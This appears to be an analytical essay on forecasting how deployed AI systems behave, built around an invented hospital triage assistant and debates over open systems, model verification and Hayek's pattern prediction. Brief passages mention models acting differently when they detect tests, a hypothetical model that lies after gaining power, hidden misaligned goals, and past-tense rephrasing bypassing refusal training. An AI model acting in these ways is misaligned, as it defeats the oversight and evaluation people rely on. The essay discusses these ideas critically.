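# Forecasting what deployed AI systems will do when relevant variables cannot be controlled or measured

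## Deployed AI systems and the variables that forecasters cannot see

Deployment is the use of an AI system by real users or organisations rather than in tests. Forecasting what a deployed system will do means predicting how it will respond to the people who use it, what they will do with the responses, or what will follow for everyone affected. Developers, regulators and customers all need such forecasts, but the outcome depends partly on who asks the questions, on the organisation that acts on the answers, on outsiders with their own plans, and on changes the developer has yet to make. Some of these causes are beyond anyone's control, and some cannot be observed in time. Working out which predictions are still reliable under these conditions, and what justifies them, is a problem for statistics and the philosophy of science as much as for the study of AI.

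Suppose a hospital is about to offer its outpatients a chat assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to reply to written messages. Patients will describe their symptoms, and the assistant will recommend care at home, an ordinary appointment or emergency care. To test it, the hospital's doctors wrote 1,000 case descriptions, agreed on the right advice for each, and gave the descriptions to the assistant. Its advice matched theirs in 900 cases. The hospital expects 10,000 patients a month to use the assistant, and the director wants to know whether nine in ten of them will get the right advice and whether they will be better off for it.

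### What the outcome depends on

What a hospital's AI assistant does depends partly on the product itself, which includes the model's weights, a system prompt and tools. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that training has fixed and that determine how the model turns a message into a reply. The system prompt is a text of standing instructions that the hospital writes and the model receives before every conversation. The tools are other programs that the model can call, in this case a web search and the appointment calendar. The assistant's behavior also depends on causes outside the product: how patients word their messages, how skilled they are with such systems, the hospital's routines, attackers who try to make the assistant misbehave, and later updates from the developer. For each cause, the hospital's staff can ask whether they can set it and whether they can measure it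 before release, if only by sampling.

| Cause | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Both | The hospital chooses a version, and the developer has every weight on record |
| System prompt | Both | The hospital writes it |
| Tools | Controllable | The hospital picks the search engine but cannot know what web pages will hold next month |
| Patients' wording | Measurable | A pilot yields a sample, but nobody can dictate how patients write |
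| Patients' skill | Measurable | A questionnaire can gauge it, but the hospital takes whoever comes |
| Hospital routines | Both | Managers set them and can observe them |
| Attackers | Neither | They choose their own methods, some of which do not exist yet |
| Later updates | Neither | The developer decides what changes and when |

These marks are rough, and they apply to the hospital. They would be different for the developer, which controls the updates and knows little about the hospital's routines. Even a record of every weight tells a forecaster little about what the system will do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis written with guidance from more than 100 experts, notes that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

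The causes that the hospital does control still matter, though. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial, offered to 5,960 American adults, that compared a chatbot given minimal instructions with two versions of an agent structured to help people prepare for a doctor's visit. Independent clinicians rated the structured agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better fitted to each patient's circumstances, and rated medical safety about equally high in all groups. Participants who used the structured agents also more often felt prepared. They answered right after the conversation, so their answers don't show how the visits went.

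### Three levels of outcome

The director's question covers the system's response (is the advice right?), what a person does with it (does the patient go to the emergency department?), and the effect on a population (do fewer patients in the district come to harm?). A forecast may concern any of these, and each depends on more causes than the one before. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) likewise treats outcomes as products of tasks, systems and users together, at scales from one query to the whole field of AI.

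*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in a large Chinese public hospital that measured a chatbot's advice, patients' use of it, and the care they received. Randomly chosen outpatients were given access to the chatbot before their appointments. In the conversation logs, the chatbot attached cautions to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of Traditional Chinese Medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Only 17% of the patients with access used it. Among all patients with access, the share of visits ending in a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from a baseline of 87%, and the share including diagnostic tests rose by 2.7 points from 23%.

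Someone who had read only the logs could have guessed the direction of both changes, but not their sizes. Chen and colleagues estimate that prescriptions fell by about 27 points among patients who actually used the chatbot. Multiplying that by the take-up of 0.17 gives the 4.6-point fall for the whole group. The chatbot's replies don't show take-up or the doctors' attitudes. The changes appeared mainly among physicians who described themselves as open to patients' input, and hardly at all among those who stressed their authority. Multiplying 27 by 0.5 would also be an unreliable forecast for a hospital where half the patients use the chatbot, because the estimate applies to people who chose to use it when offered, and the next third of patients may respond differently.

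### Experiments, confounders and a causal model

In a controlled experiment, the researcher sets one cause and keeps the others from differing systematically between groups, usually by random assignment. If Chen and colleagues had simply compared patients who used the chatbot with those who didn't, they would have mixed the chatbot's effect with the effects of whatever led some patients to use it. The users were younger, more often male and employed, and more often on a first visit. A variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome is called a confounder.

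A structural causal model makes this exact. It is a set of equations for how direct causes, including unobserved ones, produce each variable. Suppose that some patients in the invented hospital have medical knowledge (K), that this knowledge makes them more likely to write a full description of their symptoms (W), and that both K and W make them more likely to get the right care (Y).

```
        K  (medical knowledge)
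       / \
      v   v
      W -> Y
 (full      (right
 message)    care)

K = U1
W = f(K, U2)
Y = g(K, W, U3)
```

An arrow marks a direct cause, and U1, U2 and U3 stand for everything else that affects each variable. In this example, half the patients have medical knowledge (K). Of these, 80% write a full message, compared with 20% of the others. Knowledgeable patients get the right care 80% of the time after a full message and 70% after a partial one. For the other patients, the rates are 60% and 50%. A full message therefore adds 10 percentage points for either kind of patient. The hospital's records do not contain K, so they only allow a comparison of all full messages with all partial ones. Knowledgeable patients write 80% of the full messages and 20% of the partial ones, so the success rates are 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76% for full messages and 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50% = 54% for partial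 ones. The gap is 22 points, of which 12 are due to knowledge.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the general formula for such an error in a linear model: the omitted variable's own effect on the outcome, times its covariance with the included variable, divided by the included variable's variance. Here that is 0.20 × 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.12. An experiment removes this error. Suppose the hospital flips a coin to give each patient either a long intake form that draws out a full description or a short one with room for only a partial message. If both forms always work, knowledge no longer determines who writes which kind. The success rates are then 70% with the long form and 60% with the short one, which gives the true difference of 10 percentage points.

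The 22-point difference is still useful if the staff only want to know which patients are likely to go wrong, so that a nurse can ring them. It is misleading only as a forecast of how much a patient would gain by writing a full message instead of a partial one. Mukundan and colleagues likewise say that an association produced by a confounder can support useful forecasts within a given setting, but that forecasting the result of an intervention requires the causal effect.

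With real data, it is harder to separate the effect of practice from differences between users. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The difference fell to about 3 points when the comparison was made within the same narrow task, and was about 4 points after further controls for model, type of use and country. Practice may explain the remaining difference. But early adopters chose to sign up early and may differ from later users in other ways, and the data exclude people who signed up a year ago, got poor results and left. The measure of success is also open to doubt because Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded.

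### Closed tests and open use

The hospital's test of 1,000 cases came close to a closed system. Closure, which usually comes from experiment, means that outside influences and internal structure stay constant enough for regular results. The model version was fixed, the doctors had written every message, and no attackers or overworked receptionists were involved. Repeating the test would give a result near 900 again, even though language models choose their words partly at random. Once released, the assistant is part of an open system, where outcomes depend on causes that cross the system's boundary or change within it, so the same message may lead to different results in March and June. Some philosophers conclude from openness alone that prediction is impossible.

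Openness can lead to what machine learning researchers call distribution shift, a difference between testing and deployment in the mix of inputs or in causal relations. Suppose that the assistant's advice is right for 90% of full messages and 60% of partial ones. The doctors wrote only full descriptions, so the assistant scored 90% in testing. Among the patients just described, half of all messages are partial, so its accuracy in deployment is 75%. This shift in inputs means that the same model makes 2,500 wrong recommendations a month instead of 1,000. Causal relations would shift if an update made the assistant ask follow-up questions, because a partial first message would then reduce accuracy less.

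The 75% figure depends on knowing how patients write. Mukundan and colleagues point out that anyone can define a probability distribution over all possible messages, but defining one gives no reason to expect future conversations to follow it. What people type depends on their own choices, earlier replies, the design of the screen and the work going on around them.

### Three ways for a variable to be hidden

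A hidden variable is a cause of the outcome that the forecaster does not measure, whether or not it could be measured. In the invented hospital, medical knowledge is hidden only because nobody has asked about it. The 22-point gap in the records fits the account given above, but it would fit equally well if knowledge had no effect on care and a full message caused the entire gap. A short questionnaire could show which account is right, but another year of the same records would not, because both accounts predict the same records.

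Other variables don't have a value to measure yet, such as how patients will word what they write during next winter's influenza season, or the weights of a model that the developer has not trained. The forecaster has to make an assumption about these variables, perhaps that next winter's patients will write much like last winter's, and state it so that others can dispute it.

Forecasters also miss causes that nobody has thought of, and examples of these come only in hindsight. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), members of the British public consulted chatbots about written medical scenarios. One participant seems to have deliberately withheld information to check the chatbot's suggestions against it later. A hospital listing possible causes might well have left out patients who test the assistant. Forecasters cannot assume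 a range for a variable they have not thought of, but they can monitor outcomes after release, which may reveal the effects of an unforeseen cause before anyone has identified it.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that a system's performance in pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world.

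Many benchmarks, the standardised sets of tasks on which developers score their models, fail to measure the ability their designers intended. A model can often find the right option in a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, which inflates its score. Scores can also be too low, since models sometimes do worse in tests than elsewhere, and they increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

Even a sound benchmark score is weak evidence of how a system will behave in practice, which depends on how different users interact with it and what consequences follow. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which further training language models to sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. They also cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions,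 in which models with strong scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous responses.

Finally, testers cannot anticipate every way a system will fail, because people use it in too many different ways. For example, simply rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense has bypassed the training meant to make models refuse it.

These reasons call for different responses from the hospital. It can fix a badly built test by writing better cases, and it can learn how scores relate to behaviour by trying the assistant with real patients, but no test will list everything that patients and attackers will type. Researchers found the warm-model errors in an experiment, so a better-aimed test can catch some of what the usual benchmarks miss. Bengio and colleagues are therefore making a slightly too strong claim when they take that result to imply that some harms surface only in deployment. Test scores may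 still carry some information despite the gap, but the director cannot take the figure of nine in ten directly from the test.

### Variation among users

Bean and colleagues measured the gap in a case much like the hospital's. Three language models given the full text of ten medical scenarios named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. Participants who consulted the same models about the same scenarios named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Elsewhere in the transcripts, two people described the signs of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

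Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, distinguish the randomness in a model's output from "user entropy", the variety in how people phrase questions, interpret answers and adapt their work. In deployment the two compound each other. If two conversations differ slightly in wording and turn out differently, either the wording or chance could be the cause, and separating them would require sending each message many times. Schwartz and Waters object that most evaluation treats user entropy as noise to remove. They compare this to running a clinical trial without later monitoring the drug in general use, and propose large trials with panels of ordinary users to fill the gap.

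Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, come closer to isolating the effect of wording. They had a language model reword written medical cases, changing the patient's gender or making the tone more colourful or more anxious, while trying to keep the medical content the same. Five language models then decided whether each patient should manage at home, see a clinician or have a test or referral. The researchers ran each version through each model three times and took the majority answer, which reduces random variation. On the original texts GPT-4o, the best of the five, agreed with the physicians' majority verdict 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual clinicians did (90.5%). Rewriting the cases in a colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's agreement by 10 points.

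Rewording might have accidentally changed the medical facts, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation had stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average across the rewordings, and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2. MedGemma-27B, which had the lowest accuracy on the original texts, lost only 1.3. A hospital that chose its model by test score alone could therefore pick one that is more sensitive to how patients write. The models are old, and a language model's imitation of an anxious patient may not match how real ones write, so the sizes of these drops will not carry over to a current system. The experiment does show that wording can affect a model's answers independently of the illness described.

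Users also change how they write and what they ask for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example, with invented numbers, in which an excellent reply to an easy request encourages the user to try a harder one. The better of two systems then receives harder requests, and can end up with a lower overall success rate even though it does at least as well as the other system on both easy and hard requests.

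## Whether open systems rule out prediction

If outcomes depend on causes that nobody controls and that keep changing, it is tempting to conclude that nobody can forecast them. Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. To predict an outcome, a forecaster needs a regular sequence of events, such that whenever one thing happens, another follows.
2. Such sequences occur only in closed systems.
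3. A deployed AI system is never closed.

It follows that nobody can predict the outcomes of deploying an AI system. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

### Closure inside and outside the laboratory

The link between regularity and closure comes from the British philosopher Roy Bhaskar, who asked in his 1970s book *A Realist Theory of Science* why scientists need experiments. A physics class that measures voltage, current and resistance in a copper wire will find that they fit Ohm's law every time, but only because the teacher has chosen the wire and the equipment and kept the conditions steady. Outside the laboratory such regular sequences are rare, yet events there still have causes. Fleetwood, a supporter of Bhaskar, reviews the dispute in *The Critical Realist Conception of Open and Closed Systems* and sets out the inference that if laws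 were simply regular sequences of events, no law would be at work wherever the sequences broke down, and most events would have no cause. Bhaskar concluded that laws describe tendencies, meaning what a mechanism contributes even when other causes cancel its visible effect.

Closure has an intrinsic condition, which concerns the internal structure of the thing under study, and an extrinsic one, which concerns outside influences. The hospital's assistant will fail both. Its internal structure changes whenever the developer replaces the model or the hospital edits the system prompt. Outside influences change too, as patients arrive with new illnesses and new ways of describing them, attackers try new tricks, and a new law may forbid the assistant to recommend a medicine by name. If the developer allows it, the hospital could meet the intrinsic condition for a while by keeping the same model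 version and prompt. It cannot meet the extrinsic condition because it does not control patients, attackers or parliaments.

Bhaskar was arguing against the theory, usually traced to David Hume, that a causal law is only a regular sequence of events. His argument doesn't by itself settle anything about prediction. If causes keep working outside the laboratory, as he argued, forecasters still have something stable to learn about.

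### Two definitions of an open system

Fleetwood explains that critical realists, who follow Bhaskar, call a part of the world closed if it shows regularities of the form "whenever event x, then event y", including regularities that hold only on average, and open if it doesn't. This unusual definition doesn't depend on whether outside influences get in. The economists Victoria Chick and Sheila Dow, whose work Fleetwood discusses, define openness by structure instead. They call a system open if, for example, the people in it can learn, the connections between its parts can change, or influences can cross its boundary.

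The argument against prediction depends on using both definitions at once. The critical realists define a closed system as one that shows regular sequences, so it is trivially true that regular sequences occur only in closed systems. But under that definition, the presence of updates and attackers doesn't prove that a deployed AI system is open. Someone would have to examine its outcomes and find no regularity. Under the structural definition, a deployed AI system is obviously open, but the claim that open systems never produce regular sequences is then an empirical one that may be false.

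An open system can still be predictable in aggregate. In the earlier hospital example, half of all messages are full, and accuracy is 90% for full messages and 60% for partial ones. Nobody can say whether the next patient will get the right advice. But if patients' results are independent of one another, about 7,500 of the 10,000 patients in a month will get it, and in 95 months out of 100 the number will be within 85 of that. If an outside influence makes the share of full messages drift between 40% and 60%, the expected number varies from 7,200 to 7,800. The forecast is then less precise, but a director could still use it to decide how many nurses to put on the telephones.

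### Rough and temporary regularities

Critical realists accept that open systems have patterns. Fleetwood uses the economist Tony Lawson's term "demi-reg" for a rough pattern of the form "whenever event x, then sometimes, but not always, event y". For instance, when wages rise, people sometimes offer to work more hours. Fleetwood believes most of the social systems economists study are like this. He also allows for "restricted" closures, in which a regularity holds on average, closely enough for standard statistical methods, but only for a limited time or in a limited place.

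Other writers prefer to call such systems partly closed. Jan Karlsson, himself a critical realist, argued that in a workplace with no regularities at all, hours and tasks would change every day and nobody would get any work done. Fleetwood replies that rough patterns are enough to keep a workplace running, and that a regularity which lasts one year in one country is still a regularity. They disagree mostly about terminology. Both sides accept that social life is far from chaotic, which is enough for a forecaster to reject the demand for strict sequences of events. A forecaster can use a rough pattern to make a rough forecast, and can rely on a temporary pattern while it lasts.

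Knowing how long a regularity will last is harder, and Fleetwood illustrates the problem with an invented example. An economist fits a statistical model with three explanatory variables to data from 2005 to 2010, and the model passes all the usual checks. When she adds data up to 2014, the estimated effect of one variable has the wrong sign. She adds a fourth variable, and the model passes again. Fleetwood asks what use it is to know that a regularity held in the past if nobody knows whether it will continue. He doesn't think past stability shows whether it will, but he thinks knowing the underlying mechanisms helps.

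The objection applies directly to the hospital, where a single update could end a regularity overnight. But the hospital gets its data faster than the economist does. If doctors checked 400 randomly chosen conversations after an update, they would know the new accuracy to within about 4 percentage points. This check would limit how long the director relied on an outdated figure, but she still could not use it to predict what the update would do.

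### Weather forecasting

Fleetwood himself names weather systems as an example of open systems in nature. Air flows into and out of any region, the sea and the sun supply heat from outside, and nobody can hold any of it constant. Yet weather services publish forecasts every day, and airlines and farmers plan by them. Forecasters measure the current atmosphere, calculate how it will develop using physical equations, and repeat the calculation from slightly different starting points. If nearly all the runs show rain tomorrow, rain is likely. For later dates the runs differ more, and eventually forecasters stop predicting the weather on particular days and instead report what is usual for the season.

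Weather forecasts routinely succeed even though the weather is structurally open, so regular sequences do not require structural closure. A critical realist could answer that the weather must be temporarily closed whenever a forecast succeeds. But by that definition an AI system might be temporarily closed too, and one could no longer assume that it is open.

Weather forecasting disproves the general claim that open systems can't be predicted, but that doesn't mean AI systems are as predictable as the weather. The equations of the atmosphere don't change, but a developer may replace a language model within a few months. There is also no equation for how a worried patient will word a message. Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about an AI system can change what it predicts, because patients who hear that the assistant is unreliable may stop using it or describe their symptoms differently.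 Meteorologists find out the next day whether they were right, but a hospital may never learn what happened to a patient whom the assistant told to stay at home. Weather forecasting is therefore the best precedent for short-term predictions that someone regularly checks.

### Why nobody can verify a model of an open system

Another argument is that even if open systems have regularities, forecasters cannot establish that their models of them are true. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) discusses computer programs that calculate how groundwater or radioactive waste will move through rock. Government agencies wanted assurance that such programs were "verified" or "validated" before relying on them, for example to plan a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Oreskes and colleagues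 argue that neither word is justified, for three reasons.

The first is openness. To verify a statement is to demonstrate its truth, which they think is possible only in a closed system such as a mathematical proof. A groundwater model needs figures for how easily water passes through the rock, but geologists typically measure this on a much smaller scale than the model's blocks of rock, and never for every block. The measurements also rest on assumptions. The hospital's forecast likewise relies on an estimated share of full messages and on the doctors' judgement of what the right advice was.

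Another difficulty is non-uniqueness, meaning that different models can produce the same output. Suppose the hospital knows only that half the messages were full and that 7,500 of 10,000 patients got the right advice. Accuracies of 90% for full messages and 60% for partial ones would explain this, but so would 80% and 70%. Both pairs give the same overall accuracy while the mix of messages stays the same. If a new intake form raised the share of full messages to 80%, the first pair would give an overall accuracy of 84% and the second 78%. Errors can also cancel out, so that a faulty model fits the data and nobody has reason to suspect it.

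The last reason is logical. Oreskes and colleagues imagine someone who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. A visitor who finds her at home revising cannot conclude that it is raining, because she might have stayed in anyway. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Someone makes the same mistake by concluding that a model is true because a true model would match the data and this one does.

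They also object to a common way of testing models. A modeller adjusts the model to fit half the data and then "verifies" it on the other half. The second comparison usually turns out badly, so the modeller adjusts the model again, and the second half of the data is then also being used to fit the model. The hospital would do the same if its staff tuned the system prompt on 500 of the doctors' cases, tried it on the other 500, and then rewrote the prompt to correct the new errors. The final score on the second 500 cases would no longer be an independent test.

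Oreskes and colleagues' most worrying evidence is a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with what happened years later. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, and some that had fitted past data well did very badly. Usually the modellers had either misunderstood the system or failed to foresee a significant change in it. Some had also relied on records too short to show the range of conditions that could occur. Five studies are a small sample, and groundwater systems differ from AI assistants, but a hospital that tests its assistant in June and uses the results to forecast its behaviour in January is taking a similar risk.

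### What confirmation still allows

Oreskes and colleagues propose the term "confirmation" for a model's support from observations. Confirmation is a matter of degree, so they don't conclude that all models are equally bad. The more numerous and varied the observations that agree with a model, the more probable it is that its basic conception is sound. Variety matters because it can help distinguish between rival models. Another month of totals near 7,500 wouldn't help the hospital decide between the two pairs of accuracies, but checking a few hundred full messages and a few hundred partial ones separately would.

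Confirmation also allows comparisons. A forecaster can say how closely a model has matched observations, or whether it did better than another model of the same site, and can change its inputs to find out which uncertain quantity matters most. Oreskes and colleagues think models are mainly useful for guiding further study. That seems too modest for some fields, since their argument rules out only proof, and a forecast can be trustworthy without it. They list meteorology among the sciences whose models nobody can ever verify, yet people rightly act on weather forecasts.

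Their reasoning also applies well beyond open systems like groundwater. They accept that no general statement about the natural world can be certain, however much data supports it. They add in passing that "no doubt" the same holds for many artificial intelligence models. If so, a language model is in the same position as every other subject of empirical science, and the interesting question is how well the evidence confirms a particular forecast.

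### Fitness for a stated purpose

A forecaster might reply that a model only has to be good enough for a particular use, not true. Suppose the hospital will keep the assistant running this winter if at least 70% of patients get the right advice. If the accuracies are 90% and 60%, overall accuracy falls below 70% only when fewer than a third of messages are full. If they are 80% and 70%, it never does. The staff can make this decision without finding out which pair is true, but they do have to find out whether the share of full messages might fall below a third and whether anything this winter could change the accuracies themselves.

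A group working on nuclear waste models argued that a model need only be adequate for its purpose, in that case compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues objected that this assumes the regulations are adequate. The hydrologist C. F. Tsang had suggested testing a model for a specific process, site or range of conditions, and relaxing the standard of performance if the data were too uncertain to meet it. Oreskes and colleagues asked who would decide what is acceptable.

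The question is fair, but it concerns the decision rather than the forecast. Whether 70% is good enough depends on what happens in the other 30%. If the assistant told patients with a bleed around the brain to lie down, those errors may be unacceptable however few they are. A forecast can be sound even if the people using it have set a bad threshold. The danger in Tsang's suggestion is that modellers might relax the standard after seeing the results, since any model will pass if they lower it far enough. The hospital can avoid this by setting the threshold and listing the errors it will not tolerate before the test begins.

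### Arvan's argument about language models

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, has made a similar argument specifically about AI in a paper in *AI & Society*. *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan 2025) summarises it for general readers. The argument concerns alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave according to human values. Arvan treats what a language model has learned in training as a function, a rule that gives its behaviour in every possible situation. The number of possible situations is practically unlimited, and researchers can test only a tiny fraction of them. Many different functions will therefore give the same behaviour in every test but differ in situations that haven't been tested.

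Arvan's example compares a model that has learned to tell humans the truth with one that has learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and to lie from then on. Up to that moment, all possible data would fit both. Arvan thinks that looking inside the network doesn't help, because such observations also cover only a few of the possible situations. He concludes that safety tests can give only an illusion of safety. The date has passed without any AI system gaining power over humanity, but that doesn't refute his argument, because the example works equally well with a later date.

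The philosopher Nelson Goodman described this puzzle in 1955. Every emerald examined so far has been green, but it has also been "grue", a word he invented for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. As a point of logic, Arvan is right that any finite set of test results fits infinitely many functions.

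If finite evidence could never support a forecast because it always fits more than one rule, nobody could make reliable predictions about bridges or people either. The record of a bridge that has carried traffic for fifty years fits both the rule "carries traffic" and the rule "carries traffic until a certain date, then collapses". An honest accountant's record also fits the rule "honest until a large enough sum comes along". Arvan accepts the comparison with people, and says that the only way to make AI systems behave adequately is the way societies manage human beings, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But the evidence that policing deters people is also finite and fits the rule "deterrence works until a certain date", so by the same argument it cannot support Arvan's remedy.

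Arvan also expects that people would probably discover a misaligned model only after it had caused harm, because infinitely many misaligned goals would fit the same test results and hiding such goals would be a good strategy. But the number of possible functions is a poor guide to probability. Suppose the hospital has tested 1,000 messages and 9,000 are still to come, each with three possible recommendations. The number of ways to complete the pattern has more than 4,000 digits, and a completion picked at random would get about a third of the recommendations right. Real models do far better on the cases they are given, as GPT-4o did in the experiment by Gourabathina and colleagues, so training evidently doesn't amount to picking at random from all the functions that fit the examples.

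None of this rules out a model that behaves well in ordinary cases and badly in a rare one, and Arvan's argument is stronger here. Engineers can predict much about how a bridge will behave under a load it has never carried because they understand steel, but nobody has a comparable theory of language models. Arvan also notes that models can detect when they are being tested and may adjust their answers. A rule that depends on signs of a test has a plausible cause, unlike one that depends on an arbitrary date, and ordinary tests may all contain those signs. The hospital could vary its tests, for instance by mixing test cases with real patients' messages. It has no similar way to test Arvan's most serious case, a model that actually controls critical infrastructure, because a simulation may differ from the real system in ways that matter.

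The essay *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* defends attempts to understand the inside of neural networks against claims that this is impossible in general. It argues that a safety technique that depends on unproven assumptions may still work, and that a plausible account of how it could work is enough to answer a blanket objection. This is a sound reply to claims of impossibility, but a forecaster also needs evidence about the assumptions before release, because they might be false.

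The case against prediction therefore fails because its premise, that only closed systems produce regularities, is false, at least in the sense of "closed" in which AI systems are plainly open. The hospital still cannot have a guarantee, and its staff cannot tell from a test result alone how long it will remain true. They could defensibly forecast that about three in four patients will get the right advice each month until March, provided that the developer doesn't replace the model and the share of full messages stays near half. The staff can watch for both changes and will need a new forecast if either occurs.

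## Kinds of prediction that partial knowledge allows

A single forecast can combine several kinds of prediction. For example, a forecaster might predict that about three in four patients will get the right advice each month until March, provided that the model and the mix of messages stay the same. This forecast gives a frequency, the word "about" implies a range, and the "provided that" clause makes it conditional. Each kind of prediction requires different knowledge, so a forecaster who can't support one may still be able to support another.

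| Form | Example | What the forecaster must know | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single event | The next patient will get the right advice | Nearly every cause at work in that conversation | One wrong recommendation |
| Frequency | 75% of this month's patients will get the right advice | Accuracy for each kind of message, and the mix of messages | A share too far from 75% for chance to explain |
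| Direction of change | A longer intake form will raise accuracy | Which way the form's effect goes, and that nothing outweighs it | No rise in a randomised comparison |
| Ranking | Assistant A will be right more often than assistant B | Which one does better on the messages patients actually send | B doing as well or better on those messages |
| Range | Accuracy will be between 72% and 78% | Limits for each uncertain quantity | A result clearly outside the limits |
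| Exclusion | The assistant will not order medicines | Every route by which it could | One order |
| Conditional | If fewer than a third of messages are full, accuracy will be below 70% | How accuracy depends on the mix, but not what the mix will be | A month with few full messages and higher accuracy |
| Pattern | Accuracy will rise and fall with the share of full messages | How the main causes combine, but not their values | Months in which the two move apart |

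Forecasters can sometimes predict the direction of a change without knowing enough to predict its size. In the earlier example of the new intake form, the staff couldn't tell from overall accuracy alone how much the form would help, but they can still forecast that accuracy will rise. They only need to know that full messages get better advice and that the form does no harm of its own, such as making the sickest patients give up halfway.

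The ranking of two assistants can reverse when the mix of messages changes. Suppose assistant A is right for 90% of full messages and 60% of partial ones, and assistant B for 82% and 72%. On the doctors' test cases, which are all full, A scores 8 points higher. When half the messages are partial, B scores higher, by 77% to 75%. The two are equally accurate when 60% of messages are full, so to predict which will do better, the hospital needs to know only whether its share of full messages is above or below 60%.

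A forecaster can safely rule out some actions while understanding little else about a system. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of a novice playing against a powerful chess program. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. Similarly, a hospital assistant whose only tools are a web search and a calendar can't order medicines, whatever patients type, though the hospital has to check that the search tool can't also fill in forms on a pharmacy's website. The forecast that the assistant will never tell a patient with a bleed around the brain to lie down is much harder to support, because the assistant is able to write that sentence and may do so in response to messages that nobody has tested.

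Conditional forecasts are easy to misread. In the earlier example, patients who wrote full messages got the right care 22 percentage points more often, but getting a given patient to write one raised the chance of right care by only 10 points. "If a patient writes a full message" could refer to either case, so the forecaster has to say which. If the condition never occurs, the forecast is untested and shouldn't count as a success.

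### Hayek and the explanation of the principle

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued for pattern prediction in a 1964 essay, "The Theory of Complex Phenomena", and again in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (Hayek, 1974). In the lecture, Hayek illustrated it with a ball game between players of about equal skill. Someone who knew the state of every player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at each moment could probably predict the result, but nobody can find these things out. A spectator who knows the rules of various games can still soon tell which one they are playing and what kinds of action to expect.

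Hayek thought economists were in the spectator's position. They can write equations that would yield every price in a market if they had all the numbers. Nobody has them all, because the relevant facts are scattered among countless people, but the equations still describe how prices depend on one another. Hayek called such an account an "explanation of the principle". It supports a pattern prediction, which forecasts the general form or class of outcomes but not the particular event, time or size.

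The hospital has a small equation of this kind. If s is the share of full messages, a the accuracy for full messages and b the accuracy for partial ones, then

overall accuracy = a × s + b × (1 − s).

Even without values for a, b and s, the equation implies that accuracy rises linearly with s and stays between b and a, as long as a and b stay fixed and a is larger.

Hayek also explained why counting often isn't enough. He borrowed the scientist Warren Weaver's distinction between unorganised complexity, where it is enough to know how often each kind of element occurs, and organised complexity, where the result also depends on how the elements are connected. The monthly number of right recommendations is close to the unorganised kind, provided that one patient's conversation doesn't affect another's. But whether patients end up better off can also depend on how they affect one another. If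 the assistant sends forty people to the emergency department on the same evening, each of them waits longer because of the others, and an average over separate conversations wouldn't show this.

Hayek went too far, though, in saying that science cannot predict the result of the ball game. A forecaster who gives two equal teams even chances in each of hundreds of matches has made a frequency forecast that the results can support or refute.

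### Missing data and missing theory

Hayek wrote mostly about the difficulty of collecting facts. In *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, Scott Scheall of Arizona State University calls this the data problem and argues that Hayek's view implies a separate theory problem. A forecaster has a data problem when the theory contains all the relevant variables but some of their values are unknown. A theory problem means that the theory has gaps, so the forecast would be imprecise or wrong even with perfect data.

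Not knowing the share of full messages is a data problem, which the hospital's staff can reduce by reading a sample. But suppose colourful wording also lowers accuracy, as it did for GPT-4o in the experiment by Gourabathina and colleagues. The hospital's equation has no term for tone, so if patients write more colourfully in winter, the forecast will be wrong however carefully the staff count full messages. They won't find the cause by counting more, because someone first has to think of tone as a variable.

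Scheall ranks forecasts by their "predictive degree", meaning how much they exclude. A statement compatible with everything has degree 0, and one that excludes every possible event but one has degree 1. A complete theory with no data gives a pattern prediction, whose degree is between 0 and 1. A theory that lacks some of the variables gives only part of the pattern, and one with too few variables gives nothing. Other things being equal, each added variable or measurement raises the degree. But there is no general way to tell whether a full theory without data excludes more than a partial theory with all its data, and some variables matter much more than others. The hospital therefore can't decide just by counting the unknowns whether to survey this month's messages or study what else affects accuracy.

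Predictive degree is also different from reliability. "Exactly 7,512 patients will get the right advice" has a higher degree than "between 7,200 and 7,800 will", but it will almost certainly be false.

### Whether pattern predictions can fail

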